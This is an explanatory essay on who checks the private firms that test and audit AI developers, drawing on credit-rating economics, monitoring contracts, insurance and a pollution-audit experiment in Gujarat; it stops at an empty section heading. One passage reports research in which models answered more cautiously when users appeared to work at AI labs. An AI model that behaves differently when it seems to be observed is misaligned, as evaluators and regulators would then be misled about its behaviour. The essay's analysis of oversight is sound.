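# Who Verifies the Verifiers When AI Governance Technology Is Sold by Private Vendors

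## What sits between an AI lab and its regulator

Companies that train advanced AI models, known as developers or labs, make claims about those models, such as that a model refuses to help with weapons or that staff tested it before release. Most people who depend on these claims cannot check them, because the developer holds the model, the training records and the internal test results, and few governments or customers have the expertise to interpret them. Private firms and nonprofits increasingly fill this gap by testing models, auditing companies, and selling compliance software and monitoring tools. Regulators, customers and courts rely on their output. A verifier is an outside body whose reports or tools others use to judge whether a developer meets a standard. A vendor is any private supplier of such services or tools, whether or not it works for profit.

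Before there was a market for AI verification, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving outside auditors privileged, secured access to developers' private information, and having governments and civil society hold those auditors accountable. By late 2026, several US states had passed laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI. Six large companies had also agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), though the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the work. Progress on holding the auditors accountable has been slower, even though a verifier can be wrong, biased or hacked, and outsiders who could not check the developer usually cannot check the verifier either.

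### The chain of reliance

A developer makes a safety claim, and a vendor tests it or documents the evidence for it. A higher body may accredit the vendor. A regulator, customer or court then acts on the result.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard from ISO/IEC, defines the standard terms for these roles. First-party checking is done by the organisation that provides the thing being checked, or by an outside consultant it controls. Second-party checking is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a purchaser or a regulator that protects consumers. Third-party checking is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so a verifier paid by a lab can still count as a third party. Payment matters more to impartiality, which the standard defines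 separately as objectivity about the outcome.

Some researchers use the words more strictly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired and calls hired outsiders "external" auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) records the same disagreement over paid consultants. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "third-party tested" unless they know who hired the tester and who could stop it from publishing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds a criterion unrelated to fees, which is who controls the computing power and the access to the model, and who can withdraw them. A nonprofit that takes no money from a lab still depends on it if the lab can close the nonprofit's account.

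Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a verifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. The accreditor examines the verifier and may never see the AI model. The accreditor's authority can come from a government, contracts or acceptance in the market. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist yet, although a 2025 international standard sets requirements for bodies that audit a company's AI management procedures. It also recommends keeping each approval narrow, so that permission to assess classroom tutoring software would not extend to judging a model's hacking ability.

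### Four products

An evaluation measures a model by giving it questions or tasks, trying to defeat its safeguards and scoring the responses. An audit checks the company's practices against a standard, including whether staff followed the release procedure, who could overrule a safety team and how the company guards its models against theft. However, the two terms are often used loosely. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes that ISO standards use "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, but it uses "audit" for both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also includes model tests in an audit, alongside interviews and internal records.

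Compliance software connects to a company's systems, collects policies, sign-offs and log entries as evidence, and files them under the legal or contractual requirements they are supposed to meet. Technical monitoring tracks a system while it runs. One form of it is hardware attestation, in which a chip issues a signed statement about the software it is running and an outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's key. Attestation can establish which program ran, but an evaluation is needed to determine whether that program was safe.

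The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorted the market into compliance tools, technical assessment, auditing and consulting, and noted that many vendors work in several of these categories. A firm that helps a developer prepare a safety file and then judges that file is partly judging its own work. Kalkar and colleagues would bar verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, a rule they take from US law on financial auditors.

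### One claim, followed down the chain

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help build a pathogen. The claim is invented, but the access shown in the table follows current practice and proposals. The evaluator's and auditor's rows correspond roughly to the lowest two of the four assurance levels set out by Brundage and colleagues.

| Party | What it sees | What it takes on trust |
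|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data, versions without safety filters, every internal test | That its own testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Evaluator | The model's answers through an interface, with filters on and off | That this version is the one on sale; that the developer's written statements are true |
| Auditor | Release checklists, decision records, staff interviews, a sample of internal tests | That the sample is representative and nobody is deceiving the auditor |
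| Compliance software vendor | Files and log entries that the developer's systems send | That the files describe real and adequate tests |
| Monitoring vendor | Live logs, or a chip's signed statement | That the logs and keys are genuine; that someone has properly tested this exact software |
| Accreditor, if there is one | The evaluator's methods, staff qualifications and declared interests | That the evaluator worked the same way on this model |
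| Regulator | A report, sometimes with passages missing | The evaluator's measurements and the developer's account of what it withheld |
| Customer or court | A public summary, or a case file after harm has occurred | That the summary matches the full findings |

The claim changes as it passes from one party to the next. A test can fail to find an ability, but it cannot prove that a model lacks it. Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for hacking, which states that a three-week evaluation through an interface found no evidence of reliable assistance. A conclusion about pathogens would read much the same. A customer who then sees the words "independently tested" may well take them to mean the original "cannot".

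Biology evaluations are even harder for outsiders to check because the test questions and answer keys can contain information that is unsafe to publish. Without them, outsiders cannot rerun the test or judge whether it was hard enough. The evaluator may also have tested the public model correctly but not examined an internal version with fewer safeguards. Models can also change their answers depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes August 2026 work in which Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks under different user identities. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer more cautiously when users appeared to work at AI labs.

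Evaluations with more access give more confidence but cost more. Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that an engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. Neither level is likely to catch a developer that deliberately deceives. The two higher levels aim to do so, but in January 2026 they judged those not yet feasible. For now, nobody later in the chain repeats the evaluator's measurement, so a mistake in it reaches the regulator uncorrected.

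### Four ways a verifier fails

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or access tie that gives a verifier a reason to report something other than what it found. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers currently largely decide who tests them, what the tests cover, who pays and what becomes public. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that dependence on developers' money makes an evaluator's information less valuable. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay for its own embedded evaluators while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out ownership by a lab, other significant business with it and any pay that depends on findings. An evaluator that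 meets these terms may still be influenced by the hope of another contract. Outsiders cannot tell from a run of favourable reports alone whether the evaluator has a conflict of interest or the models are safe.

Compromise means an attacker or an insider gains control of a verifier's systems, keys or data. Verifiers are worth attacking because of their deep access. One evaluator may hold confidential material from several labs, along with secret test questions that a developer could use to cheat. A compromised verifier looks normal from outside, because a report signed with a stolen key passes the same checks as a genuine one.

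Lock-in means that a customer or regulator cannot replace a vendor without heavy cost or loss of records. To outsiders, it looks like routine contract renewals and late answers to simple questions. Kalkar and colleagues retell a case from earlier research in which Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on its software contractor, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about the agency's own system. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to supply it credibly, completely and on time. The software handled benefits and did not verify AI, but an AI regulator could end up in the same position if its incident records were stored in a vendor's proprietary format.

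Auditors can also be incompetent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, or the work of the missing role goes unaudited. Few people have those skills, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff and contractors. An incompetent audit can still produce a tidy report with a confident conclusion, and outsiders see nothing wrong until an incident occurs that the tests should have caught.

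A shortage of verifiers also concentrates trust in a few of them. If most labs and regulators depend on the same two or three, one biased, hacked or badly designed test misleads them all.

### Why authorities accept private checking

A government could do the checking itself, and some already do part of it. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments could not do all of the checking, because they struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new kinds of model. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff for AI auditing, whereas the developer can pay for private checking. Brundage and colleagues also argue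 that private auditors keep power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution.

The developers' main argument is confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. Developers could give governments the same access under similar terms, so confidentiality alone does not determine who should have it. Stein and colleagues treat sensitive information as a reason for public involvement. They compared nine US oversight regimes, most of them in high-risk industries, and found public bodies more deeply involved where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and harm to outsiders was uncertain and potentially severe. For example, aviation authorities take part in every stage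 of an audit, while private bodies collect and judge the security evidence for radio devices. By that reasoning, a public body should be directly involved in testing the pathogen claim, at least where the test requires examining the model's internals, and private firms could handle governance audits, security audits and tests through an ordinary interface.

The comparison describes who does the checking in each industry but, as Stein and colleagues say, does not measure whether the checking works. It therefore supports their recommendation only if existing regimes have divided the work sensibly. Both groups of researchers want public oversight of whatever private firms do, but they disagree about how much testing the state should do itself.

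### Evidence from older fields

AI verifiers have a record only a few years long. Much of what anyone knows about checking the checkers comes from four older fields.

A certificate authority is a company whose digital signature lets web browsers verify a website's identity. The website's owner obtains the certificate, and visitors rely on it without having chosen the authority, much as the public relies on an evaluator that a lab selected.

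In the United States, private companies sell voting machines to election offices. The machines' software is usually secret, and the manufacturers pay the laboratories that test the machines before use. Voters, like users of AI, must accept a result from a system they are not allowed to inspect.

Financial compliance includes the market for SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant describes a service company's security controls to the company's business customers. Software vendors collect much of the evidence for these reports, and AI compliance vendors sell a very similar product.

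Company auditing is the oldest of the four. Businesses pay accounting firms to examine accounts that investors rely on. Most private AI evaluation is also paid for by the company being evaluated, and auditing offers decades of scandals and reforms to study.

Investigators in these fields can check a verifier's report by establishing who controls a web address, recounting paper ballots or asking a bank for a balance. They could not check a report on whether an AI model could help build a pathogen in the same way, because nobody has the correct answer. The fields' findings about money and incentives therefore probably apply to AI better than methods that depend on comparing a verifier's report with the truth.

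### What each kind of evidence can prove

Economic theory can show that a verifier has a reason to distort its reports under stated assumptions about pay and reputation, but not how often real verifiers do so. A randomised experiment comes closer. Researchers change who chooses or pays the auditor for some companies but not others, so they can attribute a difference in the reports to that change, though only for that trade and place. Statistical studies cover far more companies, but companies and verifiers usually choose each other, so a lenient auditor may have attracted careless clients rather than made them careless.

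Incident records prove that a failure can happen and often show how, but they do not give a failure rate, because nobody counts the failures that went unnoticed. In hostile technical examinations, experts are given a system and try to break it. These examinations can prove that a weakness exists, but not that anyone has used it, and a failed attack may only mean that the attackers ran out of time. Case reports from journalists, courts or former staff supply detail that statistics leave out, but they sometimes give only one side of a dispute.

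The record of AI evaluators is the most direct evidence but also the thinnest, since the evaluators and the labs wrote much of it themselves. Legal texts establish what a verifier must do and who may punish it, but practice can differ a good deal from the law. A technical prototype shows that a method works at the scale of its trial. OpenMined's PySyft, software for evaluations in which neither side sees the other's secrets, has run in a trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. Brundage and colleagues report that by January 2026 it had run only on small systems outside commercial use.

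## Economic theory of checkers paid by the checked

A favourable report helps a verifier that sells its services to developers keep the client, but a false one could ruin its reputation and drive away every other client as well. Economists have studied this trade-off mostly in credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay and are usually paid by those borrowers.

### Fees against reputation

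In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has ten client labs, each worth $1 million in future profit, and finds a dangerous fault in one lab's model. If it reports the fault, that lab hires someone else and the evaluator keeps nine clients, worth $9 million. If it stays silent, it keeps all ten unless someone exposes its silence, in which case it loses them all.

An evaluator who stays silent about a fault is exposed only if the fault causes visible harm and investigators then prove that the evaluator knew about it. If the chance of harm is 30% and the chance of proof is 50%, the chance of exposure is 15%. Silence is then worth 85% of $10 million, or $8.5 million, which is less than honesty pays.

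| Case | Clients | Chance of harm | Chance of proof | Value of honesty | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30% | 50% | $9 million | $8.5 million |
| Few clients | 3 | 30% | 50% | $2 million | $2.55 million |
| Rare disasters | 10 | 5% | 50% | $9 million | $9.75 million |
| Unverifiable reports | 10 | 30% | 10% | $9 million | $9.7 million |

Any one of the three changes is enough to make silence more profitable than reporting. With *n* equal clients, silence is more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 1/*n*. If the clients differ in size, the threshold is the share of the evaluator's profit that comes from the lab being evaluated, so the largest client is the hardest to report on honestly.

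Evaluators of the most advanced models face all three problems. Only a handful of labs buy their services, the most feared disasters are rare, and secret test questions make it hard to prove that a report was bad. With three clients, a 5% chance of harm and a 10% chance of proof, staying silent is worth almost $3 million to an evaluator, compared with $2 million for reporting honestly.

The example assumes that a lab always leaves an evaluator who reports bad news, and that the evaluator cares only about money. But some labs want to hear about faults while they can still fix them. If an unwelcome report loses the client only half the time, the threshold for silence halves.

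### Shopping for ratings

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modeled the same trade-off in a market. A company with an investment to sell, called the issuer, approaches a rating agency. The agency receives an imperfect signal of whether the investment is good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while "trusting" investors take the rating at face value. After a default, investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, and if it lied, they ignore its ratings from then on.

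No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only from good ones. It inflates a rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation. That expected loss is the chance that the agency's bad signal is correct, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times the value of the agency's reputation. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. They also expect more of them for large and repeat issuers.

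Competition can make ratings worse, because an issuer can collect several and publish only the best. If an honest agency mistakenly gives a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of three agencies that err independently will do so is 49%. In the model, a market with two agencies was less efficient than a monopoly under a broad range of conditions, even though a second rating can add information.

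Sophisticated investors do not solve the problem of issuers shopping for favourable ratings. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models rational investors who cannot see which agencies an issuer has contacted. The investors pay less to allow for hidden bad ratings, but the published ratings are still noisier and lead to worse investment decisions. Outsiders would be in the same position if a lab commissioned three safety tests and disclosed only one.

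Bolton and colleagues found that upfront fees, which do not depend on the rating, remove the rating agency's reason to inflate ratings. Issuers still shop for favorable ratings unless they also have to disclose every rating they request. Upfront fees may also weaken the agency's reason to invest in accuracy, so someone would need to oversee its methods. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on pay that depends on findings works like an upfront fee.

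### The limits of reputation

Rating agencies answer that they cannot be lax because their business depends on their reputation. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examined that defence in a formal model. In the model, reputation kept an agency honest only if enough of its income came from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products became a major source of income, the agency was lax some of the time, and it always inflated ratings when its reputation was good enough.

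Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain why in *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of this literature. Investors do not know whether an agency is committed to the truth or honest only when honesty is profitable. Accurate ratings raise their confidence in the agency, and the fee for a high rating rises with it, until an opportunistic agency gains more by exploiting its reputation than by protecting it. A clean record is therefore limited evidence that the next report will be accurate. By the same logic, a large accounting firm with a small AI practice has more reason to be honest than a specialist that depends on fees from a few labs, although the specialist may well be more competent.

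Concern for reputation can also distort reports, even when fees play no part. Jeon and Lovo describe a model in which an agency that wants to look accurate ignores its own evidence when nearly everyone expects the same outcome. Most AI models will not cause a catastrophe in the next year, so an evaluator with a worrying but uncertain result protects its record by calling the AI model safe.

Some ratings keep their value even after investors stop believing them. On what Jeon and Lovo call the "regulatory license" view, issuers buy ratings because financial rules require them. Jeon and Lovo see some truth in this, since the major agencies stayed powerful after the 2008 crisis damaged their reputations. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) argue that regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more harm than having issuers pay for them. Cooley had served on the board of managers of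 Standard & Poor's Financial Services and consulted for the company. The paper's model also assumes that a rater's signal fully reveals a firm's risk, which no AI evaluation can do. The warning still matters for any law that rewards developers for holding a certificate, because they would then want one whether or not anybody believed it.

Another remedy is to stop issuers from choosing their rating agency. Mathis and colleagues advocate a "platform-pays" model. Jeon and Lovo describe a US plan in which a public board would assign the agency for an initial rating. The issuer would still pay and could shop for supplementary ratings.

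### Guarding the guardians

A regulator could hire someone to check the verifier, but that person might need checking too. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that enforcement is possible despite this regress. Some people, whom he called intervenors, enforce rules because they believe in them. Voters can act as the highest guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption. Three guards can watch one another in a circle. Ambition can also help. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff shared bribes with their supervisors until higher officials, who stood to gain in their careers, organised a sting.

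Voters can remove a bad guardian only if they learn that it has failed, and a false safety report hides the failure. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract for cases in which only the monitor can know whether it did the work. For example, Ann, a restaurant owner, pays Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If she offers a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can invent one without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same flaw. A fixed wage removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to count.

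Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The same scheme can be worked through for an AI evaluator. Suppose a regulator sends it a series of models and has secretly given one in ten, chosen at random, a known dangerous ability. The other models are safe, and a proper test costs the evaluator $100,000 and always gives the right answer. Under Rahman's formula, the payment for a correct report is the cost of the test divided by how often that kind of case occurs:

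- For a safe model that the evaluator reports as safe, the regulator pays $100,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $111,000.
- For an altered model that the evaluator reports as dangerous, it pays $100,000 ÷ 0.1, or $1 million.
- For a wrong report, it pays nothing.

An evaluator that tests every model earns an average of $200,000 per model and spends $100,000, leaving $100,000. If it skips the tests and always reports "safe", it collects $111,000 nine times in ten, an average of $100,000. If it always reports "dangerous", it collects $1 million one time in ten, which also averages $100,000. All three strategies average the same profit, so slightly higher payments make honest testing the most profitable. If both payments are 10% higher, testing leaves $120,000 and guessing leaves $110,000.

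The scheme becomes expensive when planted cases are rare. If the regulator alters only one model in a hundred, the reward for catching it must be $10 million. The scheme also depends on secrecy, because, as Rahman notes, the worker and the monitor can both avoid effort if the worker reveals which cases are planted. In the AI version, someone other than the developer and the evaluator would therefore have to run the scheme and keep the list of planted cases.

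The scheme also penalizes a checker who reports a genuine fault. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for truthfully reporting the mismatch. In Rahman's model, the workers' pay gives them enough reason to follow their instructions, so unplanned violations do not arise. AI evaluators exist to find dangers that nobody planted, so a regulator would have to investigate unexpected findings before withholding payment.

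Bribery is a problem for both answers to the regress. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, points out that guards in a circle indirectly control their own guards. He models a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before and can hide wrongdoing in return for a bribe. To prevent this, the reward for reporting must at least equal the fine the culprit wants to avoid. But a large reward also tempts the monitor to make accusations without investigating. Deterring that takes a heavy fine, so the next monitor needs a still larger reward to resist a bribe. The rewards must keep growing along the chain, and no finite budget can cover them.

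Strulovici's result assumes that investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, that neighbouring monitors can strike bargains and that no monitor has ethical motives. The result therefore makes Hurwicz's intervenors more important. Regulators can also make bribery harder by varying a monitor's incentives at random, so the briber does not know what the monitor stands to lose. *Making corruption harder* found that this can work, but the benefit depends on what the parties already know about each other.

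### Shared tools and many authorities

When several labs depend on the same verifier, whether failures happen together also matters. Suppose each monitoring tool has a 2% chance of being compromised each year. If five labs share one tool, there is a 2% chance that all five lose reliable monitoring at once. If each has its own tool and the tools fail independently, that chance falls to 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. However, the chance that at least one lab loses reliable monitoring rises from 2% to 9.6%, and the average number of labs affected stays the same. Separate tools therefore make industry-wide failure much rarer but smaller failures more common, which is a good tradeoff if the other labs' tools can still raise the alarm.

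Tools that look separate may share a weakness. Suppose all five run on a cloud service that has a 0.5% chance each year of a compromise that disables them all. The chance that all five labs are without a working tool is then at least 0.5% a year, more than a million times the figure for independent tools.

Adding verifiers can also increase risk if any one of them can vouch for anything. With 100 authorities that each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Website security has worked roughly this way, because a browser accepts a certificate from any authority it trusts. If a state licensed five IVOs with the same failure rate and accepted a certificate from any of them, the chance that at least one failed would be 4.9%. If it instead required two particular IVOs to agree, and they failed independently, the chance that both failed would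 be 1 in 10,000.

### The cost of leaving

Customers sometimes keep a verifier they know is poor because switching costs too much. Suppose a regulator pays a vendor to store and analyse AI incident reports. A rival offers the same service for $200,000 a year, but moving the records, retraining staff and rechecking old results would cost $600,000. Over a three-year contract, that adds $200,000 a year to the rival's price. The existing vendor can therefore charge almost $400,000 a year before the regulator would gain by switching, or keep its price low and let the service get worse. Vendors that expect this have a reason to bid low for the first contract and recover the discount later.

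Lock-in also protects a dishonest verifier from the consequences of losing its reputation. In the starting case of the ten-client example, suppose that five clients could not leave even after an exposure. The value of silence would rise from $8.5 million to $9.25 million, more than the $9 million from honesty. Lock-in has the opposite effect when it binds the developer being evaluated, because a developer that cannot change verifiers cannot punish an unwelcome report by leaving. The safest arrangement would let the regulator replace a verifier easily but make it hard for the developer to do so.

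### Markets for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the goals of AI regulation and private firms compete over the methods. A government would choose an outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve it, require companies to buy services from one of them, and audit the results. The private regulators could set requirements, monitor companies and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures struggle to write technical rules for AI, but that industry standards bodies should not make value judgements on the public's behalf. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would probably regulate.

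Under the plan, the government checks the private regulators by auditing outcomes, which works best for harms that happen often enough to count. A government can compare accident rates among cars under different private regulators, but it can learn very little from a year without an AI catastrophe about which regulator did its job.

Governments could also give private regulators the wrong incentives. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies see how much their regulator invests in detection before they decide how safe to be. In the model, bounties for catching unsafe companies give regulators little reason to become capable, because companies behave safely under capable regulators and leave them no bounties to earn. Paying every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught works better, but the government must be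 able to find out what they missed. Planted violations could help, because they would give a capable regulator something to find even when every company behaved safely.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under recent US bills and laws based on this model, developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* expects competition among IVOs to produce better evaluations in a "race to the top". Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and accepts no corporate donations. The rating-shopping models predict the opposite when the company under review chooses the checker and wants an easy pass. Competition would improve standards only if developers gained more from a strict verifier's approval than from a lenient one's, perhaps because customers trusted it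 more or governments withdrew licences from lax verifiers. Fathom acknowledges that industry demand for independent assurance is still too weak.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball suggests making verifiers' staff sell their stakes in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from verifiers' boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience. These rules would weaken personal ties to the labs, but a developer could still switch to another verifier.

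### Insurers as referees

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has its own capital at stake. In the rare-disaster case above, the silent evaluator faced a 2.5% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $250,000. The chance of harm was 5%. If the developer had a $300 million policy and courts held it liable for at least that amount when harm occurred, the insurer's expected loss would be $15 million, and nobody would need to prove that the insurer had known about the fault.

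Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can still reduce harm where companies already have too little reason to be careful, for example because they could cause more damage than everything they own could cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives nuclear power as a precedent. Insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, though he completed the research before joining and without its funding.

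Insurers have weaknesses too. Their losses stop at the policy limit, so a $30 billion disaster costs the insurer in the example no more than a $300 million one. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout describes lawyers, provided by cyber insurers, who stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings with the hacked company because the findings might have become evidence of negligence.

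Many insurers do not want to cover AI damage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites a news report that US state commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. One faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once, so insurers cannot count on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the losses.

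Verifiers would still be needed if insurance were compulsory. CSIS explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safety controls exist, and it recommends licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check both. An insurer that hired the IVO itself would have a financial reason to want an accurate report, whereas a developer may want a favourable one.

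Trout favours a narrow mandate to get insurers to cover catastrophes. It would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, and bar companies from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Labs in a mutual would have a reason to watch one another because they would pay for one another's disasters, but they would also own the body that judged them. Trout replies that no single lab would control the mutual's board, but this offers little protection if all the labs want looser standards. A single mutual would also concentrate trust, because one error in its risk estimates would affect every lab it insured.

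## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the auditor

In theory, a checker who depends on a client's fees has a reason to slant reports in the client's favour. Testing whether real checkers do this requires repeating their measurements, then changing who hires them and seeing whether the reports change. Economists did both with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat between 2009 and 2011. Psychologists have run smaller experiments on whether checkers who are trying to be honest still favour whoever hired them.

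### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence over a false report.

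Before starting the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) learned from regulators, auditors and plants that nobody trusted the audit system. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At the average price paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the samples they reported.

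The researchers worked with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly placing 233 in a reformed system and leaving 240 in the ordinary one. In the reformed system, each plant had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.

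In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, which measures how widely those readings vary. They averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged those two numbers to get the auditor's score. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the back-checker agreed on average. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

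Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed emissions again and obtained samples from 408 plants.

### False reports and real emissions

The back-checks exposed widespread false reporting in the ordinary system. For suspended particles, a mixture of dust, soot and droplets, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of back-checks were over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

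The gap between reports and reality was much smaller in the reformed system. The approximate shares for all pollutants, in the final season of audits, were:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Back-check readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings in the reformed system still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Part of the gap between audits and back-checks may have reflected real differences in pollution. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off before an unannounced back-check. However, auditors in both groups scheduled visits the same way, so this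 cannot easily explain why the gap nearly closed in the reformed group.

Plants in the reformed system went on to pollute less, with average emissions in the final survey 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the ordinary group. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group enlarged the average difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

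The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the board's penalties. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

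### Which change did the work

Every plant in the reformed group got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot measure what each would have achieved alone. The accuracy bonus was added a year later, which gives some separate evidence about its effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group. There was no jump in the ordinary group, which makes it less likely that some other change at the same time explains the result.

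The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants, presumably because they realised there could be more.

The researchers could rule out the explanation that better auditors had volunteered for the reformed system, because fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants. The extra income is also unlikely to have made auditors more honest in general, since a firm would have had that income in both settings.

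Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would do little to stop a lenient auditor from winning more work. With random assignment but no back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. A fee below the cost of sampling would give an auditor a reason to skip the samples, no matter who assigned the auditor. Back-checks also replace the planted cases in Rahman's contract for monitors, because pollution varies too much for an auditor to guess the reading reliably without measuring it.

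### What survived of the reform

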